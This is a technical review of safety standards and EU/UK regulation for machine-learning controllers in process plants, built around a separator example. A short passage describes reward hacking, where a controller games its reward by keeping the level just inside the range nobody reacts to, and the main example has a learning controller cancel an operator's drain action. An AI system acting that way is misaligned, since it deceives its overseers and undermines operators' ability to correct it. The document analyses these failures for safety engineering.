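Even when limits restrict what a controller may do, what it learned about the plant can go out of date. TR 5469 distinguishes two ways this happens. In *data drift*, the inputs start to differ from the training data, for example because a technician has fitted a new sensor with a different bias. In *concept drift*, the relationship between the inputs and the correct output changes. If a machine runs faster than before, the same measured distance to a worker may no longer be safe.

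The operator's decision to make room for a slug resembles concept drift. The readings are the same as on any other day, but the right level is now 0.4 metres instead of 0.5. A drift detector that monitored only the readings would not detect the change.

Drift gives plants a reason to retrain, but engineers have to know when it is safe to install a new version and how to detect an update that has gone wrong. Myklebust and colleagues propose extra lifecycle phases for monitoring an AI system's inputs and outputs and deciding when to retrain it. They point out that existing functional safety standards do not cover these phases. Their proposal is for AI inside a safety instrumented function (SIF), so it would not cover a controller in the BPCS.

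Reinforcement learning adds the problem of *exploration*, in which a program tries unfamiliar actions to see whether they earn a higher reward. TR 5469 warns that a program that controls process parameters and explores at random can be at least as dangerous as a robot that explores at random, unless engineers have properly disconnected the program from the hazardous process. Safety rules that prevent dangerous trials also limit what the program can learn about danger. This is a strong reason to train the program in a simulator, as Yokogawa did for the column at Yokkaichi.

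A related problem is *reward hacking*, in which a program finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a controller might avoid manual interventions by keeping the level just inside the range where nobody reacts. One suggested remedy is an independent system that checks whether the program has earned its reward. On the separator, that check would have to account for what the operator was trying to do.

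### Assuring a controller that learned by trial and error

Under TR 5469, a learning controller in class II needs additional methods, which developers choose themselves. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the more complete procedures, AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which was designed for models that learn from labelled examples.

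AMLAS-RL has six stages, each of which produces evidence for a written safety argument:

1. Define the component's role and its safety requirements.
2. Translate these into requirements that engineers can train and test for.
3. Plan the training, the developers' tests and the independent verification.
4. Design the reward and train the controller.
5. Have a separate team verify the result.
6. Test the controller in the complete system and log its errors.

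The third stage differs most from the original method. A reinforcement-learning program generates its own data by acting, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. The team has to justify the simulator instead, including its accuracy and the range of situations it covers. Requirements and error logs must also address sequences of actions, because an action may look harmless on its own.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

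| | Missions that reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Missions with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | No more than 20 | No more than 10% |
| Developers' tests, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Independent tests, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Independent tests, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed to meet two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the team should go back to the third stage. The developers did not have access to the verification plan, so they could not have trained the vehicle to pass that test.

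The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error on 60.2% is about three percentage points, so the developers had not shown that the true rate was above 60%. With 250 trials it is about six points, so 57.6% does not show that the rate was below 60% either. The vehicle was required never to stay in an unsafe zone longer than 20 steps, and an average of 15.94 steps is compatible with many missions that broke this limit. The clearest result is the average of 23.48 steps near the obstacle, which shows that some missions exceeded the limit.

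The simulated drain test suggested earlier for the separator is targeted in the same way. But Imrie and colleagues take the system's safety requirements as given. If the hazard analysis has not identified the conflict, none of the later stages is designed to find it. Like a service history, the evidence also covers only the version that the team tested.

Carmakers are developing similar methods. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 adds safety requirements for AI to the usual automotive development cycle. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component that is hard to verify with a simpler monitor, which software generates from a formal specification. If the AI fails without any sign, the monitor moves the system to a safe state. This works for failures that someone can specify in advance, but like other monitors, it cannot detect problems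 that arise while the controller is working correctly.

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes that approval of a controller that keeps learning should cover a range of permitted change instead of a single version. The framework is for autonomous robots and measures how far a robot's current behaviour is from a certified region. The distance is zero inside that region. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can measure this distance directly, so each approval has to specify substitute measurements.

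The separator's nightly drain test could supply one of those measurements. This would give the model-change protocol mentioned in TR 5469 a definite limit to enforce. It would also protect operators from one kind of conflict at level C, where the grid assumes that learning has already stopped.

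## What regulators and laws ask for, 2021–2026

Safety law applies to plant owners even where no standard does, so the lack of a standard does not excuse an accident. Since 2021, regulators and lawmakers in Britain and the European Union have begun to work out what that law should require of AI. Their most specific rules ensure that a person can intervene, but the operator at the drain valve needs more than that.

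### Great Britain: what is reasonably practicable

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers in Great Britain to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a fatal mine collapse. An employer must weigh each risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

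In the earlier separator example, the controller cancelled the operator's alarm response, which raised the frequency of overflows from 0.0001 to 0.001 a year. Suppose that a position switch on the drain valve, with a fixed rule limiting the controller while the drain is open, would reverse that increase. If an overflow would do £20 million of harm, the switch and rule are worth 0.0009 × £20 million, or £18,000 a year, and £180,000 over ten years. If they cost £15,000, the owner clearly has to install them. The owner might have to even if they cost £250,000, because a cost somewhat above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

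Companies rarely do this calculation for every precaution, because following a recognised standard, such as IEC 61511 for a safety instrumented system (SIS), usually counts as good practice. But it counts only for the hazards the standard covers. For other hazards, the owner has to justify its precautions by assessing the risk directly.

Regulations of 1999 also require employers to make a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, and to review it if they have reason to suspect it is no longer valid. An operator's complaint that the drain has stopped working would be such a reason. British law therefore requires an owner to analyse a foreseeable conflict that could hurt somebody, but it does not specify whether the operator or the controller should prevail. The owner could let the operator overrule the controller, limit what the controller can do, or fit a bigger drain, provided the remaining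 risk is low enough.

### Advice to the nuclear regulator, 2021

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges Britain's nuclear sites against broad safety principles. For ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), consultants examined whether those principles and their supporting guides would work for AI. They found the principles sound but thought inspectors would need new guidance to apply them.

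Existing standards offer little help in choosing substitute methods. The consultants found little detailed argument linking the techniques in IEC 61508 to the reliability they are supposed to produce. The experts who wrote such standards relied on their experience of ordinary software. If an owner cannot use a recommended technique on a neural network, there is therefore no stated reason for the technique that would help the owner work out an equivalent.

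The consultants also expected that an owner would have to show why a simpler design without AI could not do the same job. ENEOS could have made that case at Yokkaichi, where conventional control had failed to cope with the weather. It would be harder to justify using AI on a separator that a PID controller already handles well.

The consultants warned that too little trust in AI leads operators to intervene unnecessarily and too much leads them to miss faults. They thought AI might challenge the human factors principle that designers should rely as little as possible on human action to keep a plant safe, and should justify how they divide safety actions between people and equipment. The principle may assume that engineered equipment is more trustworthy than people, which might not be true of AI. The consultants compared three arrangements: AI alone, AI with a person as backup, and a person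 who keeps the task even though AI is available.

This comes close to deciding who prevails in a conflict, but it assigns separate safety tasks in advance, whereas the separator's operator and controller both act on the same liquid level.

Another nuclear principle is that a plant should not need human action in the first 30 minutes after a fast-acting fault. The consultants asked whether that period would still be reasonable with AI. In the earlier example, the separator's level rose from alarm to trip in 200 seconds, so a designer who applied the principle would give the operator's response no credit, and the controller could not take that credit away.

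The study mostly assumed that an AI system would stop learning before it entered service. If a system kept learning, the consultants warned, even subtle recalibration could undermine the safety analysis and its assumptions about operators. Owners would have to update their safety cases (the documents that argue why a site is safe) much more often, and the consultants suggested that the simplest solution may be not to allow such systems. An existing principle allows changes to a safety system's logic or trip settings only through secured maintenance arrangements. But the separator's controller is not a safety system, so that principle would not stop it from learning.

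ONR's consultants also pointed out that a reliable system in a complex environment could "carry out its function perfectly as specified but still cause an accident". This describes the drain-valve conflict well, but they did not turn it into a test.

They recommended guidance on data and human factors, more research, and a scale from 1 to 4 for how hard an AI system is to assure, based on the system's autonomy and how critical it is to safety. An adviser with a minor safety role is at level 1 and a fully automatic system at level 3 or 4. Industry could start with the easy cases and learn from them. The separator's controller acts without approval, so it would be at least level 3 and get close scrutiny, but an assessor would still have to think of the possibility that the drain is opened.

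### Adapting risk assessment, 2025

Colin Chambers, a scientist at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adapted four familiar hazard analysis methods to try to prompt better questions about AI. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) applies them to a driverless vehicle that carries parts around a factory. HSE funded the work, but it does not necessarily reflect HSE policy.

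One of the methods is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team applies guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to each part of a process and asks what could go wrong. Chambers added words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". A team studying the separator could use "drift" to ask whether the controller's response to an open drain might change. But these words describe ways an AI system can perform badly, and the controller cancels the drain's effect when it is working well. The team would need another guide word, perhaps "counteraction", and would have to apply it to the operator's actions as well as the controller's.

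Chambers recommends real-time detection and adaptive control to deal with drift. Detection would help operators, but a controller that adapts to a changing plant may become less familiar to them.

Chambers also adapted layer-of-protection analysis. In one scenario, drift causes a navigation error once in ten years, and four layers stand between that error and a collision.

| Protection layer | Assumed probability of failure | Chambers' comment on independence |
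|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own anomaly detection | 0.1 | May fail together with the main AI if both trained on similar data |
| Operator's remote override | 0.1 | Depends on fatigue and response time |
| Separate collision avoidance using laser sensors | 0.01 | Different sensors and algorithm make shared failures less likely |
| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software, but an operator must press it |

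Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000. But this treats the layers as independent, despite the comments in the last column. If the same tired operator misses both the override and the button, those two layers count as one, and the result only just meets the target. If the anomaly detection also fails whenever the main AI does, the rate is one collision in 10,000 years, ten times worse than the target.

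Chambers concludes that analysts cannot assume independence between layers in AI systems. Credit for the override also depends on the vehicle carrying out the operator's command, a difficulty the worksheet does not mention. Opening a drain, however, gives the separator's controller no command to carry out.

The factory example is conceptual, and its probabilities were not measured. It shows that engineers can fit AI into familiar worksheets, but it does not show that the new worksheets find more hazards than the old ones. Chambers presents the approach as a first step for simple AI systems and warns that periodic or triggered reassessment can miss risks that change over time. This warning applies to a controller that is updated nightly.

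### The power to override, under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has more explicit rules about people overruling machines. They apply to "high-risk" systems, the most strictly regulated kind that the Act still permits. Under Article 14, the design of such a system must let the people who oversee it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice unexpected behaviour
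- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A plant that required operators to telephone for permission before stopping the AI might therefore have to change its procedure. Article 14 is about stopping the AI, which is much closer to what the operator of the separator needs than IEC 61511's manual shutdown, which stops the process.

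If the separator's controller were high-risk, Article 14 would let the operator overrule it, but only by using the override. As with any manual mode, the operator would first have to realise that the controller was counteracting their actions. The duty to help people notice unexpected behaviour might justify an alert whenever the controller counteracts an open drain, but Article 14 does not mention cases where the operator and controller act against each other.

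The Act's risk management rules come closer to requiring an analysis of the conflict. The provider, usually the company that develops the AI, must identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health and safety. A developer that sells one controller to many plants may not know which plants have a drain valve that operators use, so it would need to ask each owner.

High-risk systems may continue to learn in service, but their providers must address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data for later learning. Changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered do not count as a substantial modification. This is more permissive than IEC 61508's rules for modifying software. A provider could get approval for a range of permitted change, much as Eide and Holt propose for robots. This would protect the operator only if the range limited how far the controller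 may counteract the drain.

### When a plant's AI is high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, which includes digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Ordinary refineries and chemical plants are not on that list, although a plant that feeds natural gas into a public network might be covered.

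Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), an AI system in a listed sector is high-risk only if it directly protects people or property from physical harm, which excludes a system that only improves efficiency. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as an example of a system in scope. It excludes a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of the tool. An owner could make the same argument for a level controller with a separate SIS.

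The examples are sometimes inconsistent. One system that detects anomalies in electricity grid data to support operators' decisions is classified as high-risk, but another with almost the same description is not.

AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an independent assessment before sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat AI in these products as a safety component if its failure could endanger people, even if its purpose is efficiency. The draft gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance, where a malfunction might cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide.

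A separator is a pressure vessel, so a manufacturer that sold one with a learning controller built in could fall under this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers an owner who connects a controller to an existing vessel through the plant's control system. The European Commission counts drift as a possible malfunction, and preventing a protective response as a way of endangering people. Cancelling the drain could prevent such a response without any malfunction. But classification depends on whether some malfunction could endanger people, and an owner would reply that the SIS prevents that.

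In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the meaning of "safety function", so that a system meant solely for optimisation or automation does not perform one. It kept the alternative test, which is whether a failure would endanger people. The draft guidelines predate this change and are not binding. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

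As of December 2026, none of the high-risk rules apply. They are due to take effect on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the supporting standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Owners therefore have no harmonised standard that explains how to satisfy Article 14.

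Systems already in use when the rules take effect remain exempt unless their design changes significantly. For a controller that learns online, the question is again whether a parameter update counts as a design change, as it was under IEC 61508. If it does, a significant update could end the exemption within a day of the rules taking effect; otherwise, the controller could keep learning for years outside the Act. A provider would probably argue that learning was part of the original design, which would favour the controllers whose behaviour changes most.

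### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), deals with learning more directly. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to CEGate's *The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), and has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That wording clearly fits online learning, but whether it fits a frozen controller is less clear.

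If machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. The machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand.

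These rules do not determine whether the operator or the controller prevails, but the last two would help in a conflict like the one on the separator. The manufacturer would have to consider how the controller might learn to resist an operator, and the operator would get a warning that the outlet was about to close.

The separator is outside the regulation, because "machinery" means an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system. A compressor on the gas line qualifies, but the vessel and its pipework do not. Several machines can count as one if they work together as a whole, but a process made up mostly of vessels and pipes is still not a machine. The regulation also excludes machinery on seagoing vessels and mobile offshore units, where some oil and gas separators operate.

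A later change to a machine counts as a "substantial modification" only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A controller's learning therefore does not count if the manufacturer planned it, which makes the original risk assessment particularly important.

The July 2026 law exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including human oversight, to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

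Even then, the manufacturer's assessment would cover only the machine, while a conflict can involve the rest of the plant. Suppose the compressor has a learning controller that begins to draw more gas from the separator whenever the level falls. This slows the operator's drain, just as opening the gas valve did in the earlier example. The compressor stays within its defined task, its display correctly shows a higher speed, and the operator can stop it at any time. But the compressor's manufacturer may not know that the drain exists, and the operator at the drain valve has little reason to suspect that the compressor is the cause.

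## The third edition of IEC 61508, 2025–2026

While the European Union was postponing its rules on high-risk AI, IEC was finishing the first revision of IEC 61508 since 2010. The third edition is the first to set out which AI techniques the standard covers. It also adds a little on human factors, mostly by referring to other documents.

### From the first draft to the final vote

IEC released a committee draft at the start of October 2022 and gave national committees until January 2023 to comment. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, predicted that parts of the draft would make some people "very unhappy", especially the almost complete omission of cybersecurity.

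Another two years passed before IEC circulated a draft for vote on 14 February 2025. Voting closed on 9 May. IEC warned on the cover that the text could still change and that nobody should use it for reference. By 1 June 2026 IEC had registered the final text of Part 3, the software part, for formal approval, according to Albania's standards directorate.

Voting on the final text of Parts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026. As of early December, the entry for Part 1 in IEC's catalogue lists neither the result nor a publication date. National committees can approve or reject a final draft but cannot amend it, so if they approved this one, the published text should be very close to what they voted on. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and *Understanding IEC 61508*, a 2025 blog post by the consultancy Gofore, gives 2027.

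The 2025 draft proposed a "stability date" of 2028, meaning that IEC intends to leave the contents unchanged until then. The third edition could therefore be revised a year or two after publication, much sooner than the second, which has lasted 16 years.

### Which AI the draft covers

The Part 1 draft adopts the three technology classes of TR 5469, which grade AI techniques by how far existing standards can assure them. In the version that BSI released for public comment, IEC 61508 applies to class I techniques without further conditions. It applies to class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in preparation. The scope does not mention class III software.

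The scope leaves out class III but does not forbid its use. A developer who put a class III network in a safety function would have no clear basis for claiming that the software complied.

A note adds that developers can apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including class III. This is reasonable, since running a neural network does not make a processor wear out faster. But a buyer could easily mistake the hardware's SIL for that of the whole function. Suppose the separator's trip hardware fails on 0.0044 of demands, which is in the SIL 2 band, and a class III network running on it makes the wrong decision on one demand in 50. The whole function then fails on about 0.024 of demands, which is only SIL 1. In practice nobody would know the network's error rate, which is why the technique is in class III.

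For class II, the draft improves on the 2010 edition, which left engineers to argue about what one table entry on AI fault correction meant. That entry may remain, because IEC's lists of changes do not mention it. If the new definitions follow TR 5469, a developer could still put almost any network in class II by naming enough methods, but class II would now bring a specific set of extra requirements.

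The draft is less clear about how binding those requirements are. Its list of normative references, the documents whose content counts as part of the standard's own requirements, contains three other parts of IEC 61508 and two general guides on writing safety standards, but not TS 22440. A developer could cite this omission if an assessor relied on the scope to insist on TS 22440.

### The unclear sentence in Part 3

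The software part matters most to anyone developing a neural network, but its draft scope is harder to follow. In the item on AI, as BSI reproduced it, the document applies to class I, and classes II and III are listed after a semicolon without a verb. IEC may have meant the software rules to apply to all three classes, or it may have left out words that set conditions for classes II and III like those in Part 1.

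The two drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions. Part 1 refers to clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4, and Part 3 refers to clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the IEC draft of Part 4, clause 3.2.17 defines a term for checking the output of software tools, so the numbers in Part 3 seem to be correct, although its sentence seems to be wrong.

Part 1's version is probably closer to what IEC intended, since its general requirements apply to every part. According to the foreword to the Part 3 draft, the draft's only material on AI, security and human factors is a set of references in the scope to outside guidance (IEC, 2025). So even if Part 3 did apply to class III, it would give developers no new methods for assuring a class III network.

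### What the final text keeps

The final IEC text of Part 4 still defines all three classes, and IEC's summary of the final Part 1 still lists a clarification on AI. The summaries omit the conditions for each class. Only the published text will show whether class III is still missing from Part 1's scope and whether IEC has repaired the sentence in Part 3.

The table compares the main changes listed in the 2025 drafts with those listed for the final text. A change missing from the right-hand column may still be in the standard.

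| Subject | Drafts for vote, 2025 | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Part 1 | Scope clarified | Scope clarified |
| AI, Part 3 | References to outside guidance only | Not listed |
| Human factors, Part 1 | Requirements in hazard and risk analysis, otherwise outside guidance | The same |
| Competence of people | Not listed | More detailed requirements |
| Methods for modifying software | Back to their 2010 status, and clarified | Not listed |
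| Regression testing | Requirements clarified | Requirements added |

The line on modification implies that IEC changed those methods in an earlier draft and then reversed the change. A controller that learned online inside a safety function would therefore face much the same obstacle as under the 2010 edition, which requires authorisation and an impact analysis for each change. Nothing in the lists deals with software that changes itself.

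Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. It suits periodic retraining well. If a retrained network performed a safety function, engineers could run the previous version's tests on the new one before installing it. The IEC summary of the final Part 3 also mentions an annex on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, that term meant ordinary software that engineers adapt to a plant with configuration data, such as a list of trip points, so the annex may not be about machine learning.

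IEC has also revised the annex in Part 7 on software that is "proven in use", adding explanations and examples, according to its summary. This annex would matter for a frozen controller with a long service history. Ladkin worked on an earlier version of the revision and reported near-universal agreement that the annex was not enough, but a lot of disagreement about what to add. Similarly, according to Gofore, the new edition makes some provision for algorithms whose behaviour is not fully predictable, but how much statistical testing is enough remains an open question.

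### Human factors

Ladkin also had a large part in the 2022 draft's text on human factors. He said it was slightly more detailed than before and consisted mostly of references to existing literature. A separate IEC standard on human factors in functional safety was supposed to go further, but the project "fell through". Ladkin thought he and others might revive it once key people had more time.

In both the 2025 draft and the summary of the final text, IEC limits its own human-factors requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and relies on outside guidance for the rest. This placement is useful for the separator, because a conflict between the operator and the level controller has to be identified in the hazard analysis, if at all. The later stages deal mainly with the safety functions that the analysis has called for.

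The Part 4 draft defines human factors, or ergonomics, as "usability and interaction" between people and products, systems or environments. This definition includes an operator opening a drain while a controller closes an outlet. The draft defines human error as a discrepancy between the action a person took or omitted and the intended or required one.

This definition is fairer to the operator than the one in either edition of IEC 61511, because it does not depend on the result of an action. The operator meant to open the drain and did so. Even if the controller cancels the effect, the action is an error only if a procedure required something else.

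Little follows from these definitions. A note in the Part 1 draft says that a person can be part of a safety-related system, but that the standard does not consider human-factor requirements for the design of such systems "in detail". Suppose a safety function consists of an alarm, an operator and a button that closes the separator's inlet. The draft classifies the software behind the alarm screen as safety-related and grades the methods for developing it, but the designer needs other sources to determine whether a tired operator can understand the screen in time.

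The introduction to the Part 1 draft states that a safety strategy "shall also consider the influence of humans", which sounds stricter, but the drafting rules that ISO and IEC share don't allow requirements in an introduction. An assessor who wants to insist on the point needs a numbered clause, and the change list refers to clause 7.1.2.3. That clause is in the general lifecycle requirements, not under hazard and risk analysis, so an assessor might argue that it applies more widely than the summary suggests.

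IEC 62508, on the human side of dependability, is one possible source of outside guidance. Its second edition (IEC, 2025) puts less emphasis on user-centred design and error rates, and more on how an organisation can support people in their work. This could help a plant decide, for instance, to give operators standing permission to switch the controller to manual. It would probably help less with designing a display that shows the controller reacting to the drain.

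The more detailed competence requirements, which appear only in the final list, could be at least as useful. A hazard analysis team is much more likely to ask how the controller responds to an open drain if someone on the team knows how the controller learned. Whether the new requirements call for such knowledge will depend on their exact wording.

### TS 22440, the specification for class II

ISO and IEC began work on TS 22440 soon after publishing TR 5469. ISO's catalogue shows Part 1 as a registered project from May 2024. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can set requirements, so a developer will be able to comply with TS 22440 or fail to. It has three parts:

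- **Part 1** contains the requirements. DIN, the German standards body, describes it as intended for use together with functional safety standards.
- **Part 2** gives guidance.
- **Part 3** gives examples of application. It was at the committee-draft stage in April 2026, when the comment period closed, according to Serbia's standards institute.

All three parts cover the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, including one in which a conventional safety function protects AI-controlled equipment. This time the AI subcommittee, SC 42, is writing the series jointly with SC 65A, the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. That should make the documents easier to fit together.

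If IEC publishes the new IEC 61508 first, developers of class II software will have to combine it with requirements that are still in draft. They could use TR 5469 in the meantime.

It is not yet clear how TS 22440 will treat a controller that keeps learning. ISO/IEC's public description of the series lists "adaptive learning" among AI's strengths and unpredictable behaviour among the difficulties, but does not mention a person's power to override the system or treat online learning as a separate case. TR 5469 assumed that AI would learn only during development unless the AI had no effect on a safety function. If Part 1 of TS 22440 made that assumption a requirement, the separator's controller would have to stop learning before it entered service, because it affects how often the trip has to act.

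Since the separator has a conventional trip, TS 22440 should cover it. But IEC 61508 requires TS 22440 only for class II software within the scope of IEC 61508, and an ordinary level controller is not such software. TS 22440 would be used only if the separator's owner chose to apply it or a regulator or customer asked for it.

### IEC 61511 stays as it is

In February 2026 IEC released *IEC 61511:2026 SER*, a bundle of existing documents on the process-industry standard that looks like a new edition. It contains the 2016 text of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment, the 2016 texts of Parts 2 and 3, and two technical reports from 2018 and 2020.

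There is little sign of when a real revision will come. *MT 61511*, a page from the standards retailer iTeh, lists an IEC maintenance team for the standard, but this does not show that a third edition is under way. IEC (2016) gives a stability date of 2028 for Part 3. Such dates are a poor guide to what IEC will do. For Part 1, IEC (2016) originally gave 2019, but IEC amended the text in 2017 and has not replaced it since.

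The new scope on AI will not automatically apply to process plants that follow IEC 61511 until IEC revises that standard. Under the Part 3 draft of IEC 61508, its requirements apply through another committee's standard only if that standard refers to them or includes them. The current edition of IEC 61511 does neither for the technology classes, because it dates from 2016, eight years before TR 5469 introduced them.

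The new edition will probably reach plants first through the equipment they buy. For example, a manufacturer might sell a level transmitter with a small neural network that recognises when sand is clogging it. The manufacturer could develop it under the third edition of IEC 61508, treat the network as class II and apply TS 22440. The plant's assessor, working from IEC 61511, would then receive a certificate based on a class that IEC 61511 does not contain. The assessor would have to learn what class II means and decide whether the manufacturer's assumptions about the crude oil hold at that plant.

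The two standards would also define human error differently, so a manufacturer and a plant owner could disagree about whether an operator had made a mistake at a drain valve.

### The separator under the new text

Suppose that in 2027 an owner voluntarily applies the third edition directly to the separator. The learning controller adjusts the main outlet, a program updates the controller every night, and a conventional safety instrumented system (SIS) closes the inlet when the liquid level reaches 0.9 metres.

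The assessor would first have to determine whether the controller performs a safety function. If it only holds the level at its target, it does not, and its technology class does not matter under IEC 61508. The assessor could then approve the SIS without knowing whether the controller is a simple linear rule or a deep network.

The assessor would have to examine the hazard analysis more closely and check whether it covered human factors, such as whether an operator can respond in the 200 seconds that the level may take to rise from alarm to trip. The Part 1 draft also requires the analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, which would include an intruder opening the drain to let gas escape. An operator who opens the same valve with permission and for a good reason is doing neither, so only the human-factors requirement could make the analysis cover that case.

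If human factors include the interaction between people and systems, a good assessor could reasonably use the announced changes to ask what the controller does when somebody opens the drain. But the changes do not require that question. A team could satisfy a general duty to consider human factors by listing slips, fatigue and poor displays, all of which concern operator error.

The new equipment requirements would not lead anyone to ask the question either. IEC adds requirements in Part 2 on diagnostic functions and common cause failures. These should help when two transmitters clog in the same dirty crude, but when the controller cancels the drain, there is no fault to diagnose and no second device has failed. IEC has also moved the software failure analysis to the software architecture design stage, where its findings are easier to act on, but the analysis still starts from software that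 fails.

If the owner also gave the controller a modest safety function, such as opening the outlet fully whenever the level passes 0.8 metres, the assessor would have to ask many more questions. The network's class would matter, and TS 22440 would apply if it were class II. The developers would have to follow the software methods and repeat their tests after a change. The nightly updates would almost certainly have to stop, because nobody authorises them or analyses their impact.

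But the drain-valve conflict happens at around 0.5 metres, where the added safety function does nothing. A controller with that function could cancel the drain just as one without it could. The owner can also avoid most of the extra questions by keeping the safety function in the conventional SIS, which is good engineering but does not resolve the conflict.

No announced change would make the assessor ask who should prevail while the level is below the trip point.

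Even if an assessor thought of everything, a simulated drain test that satisfied them one day could be out of date after the controller's update that night. The new rules on regression testing would not require anyone to run the simulation again, because the controller is outside the safety function.
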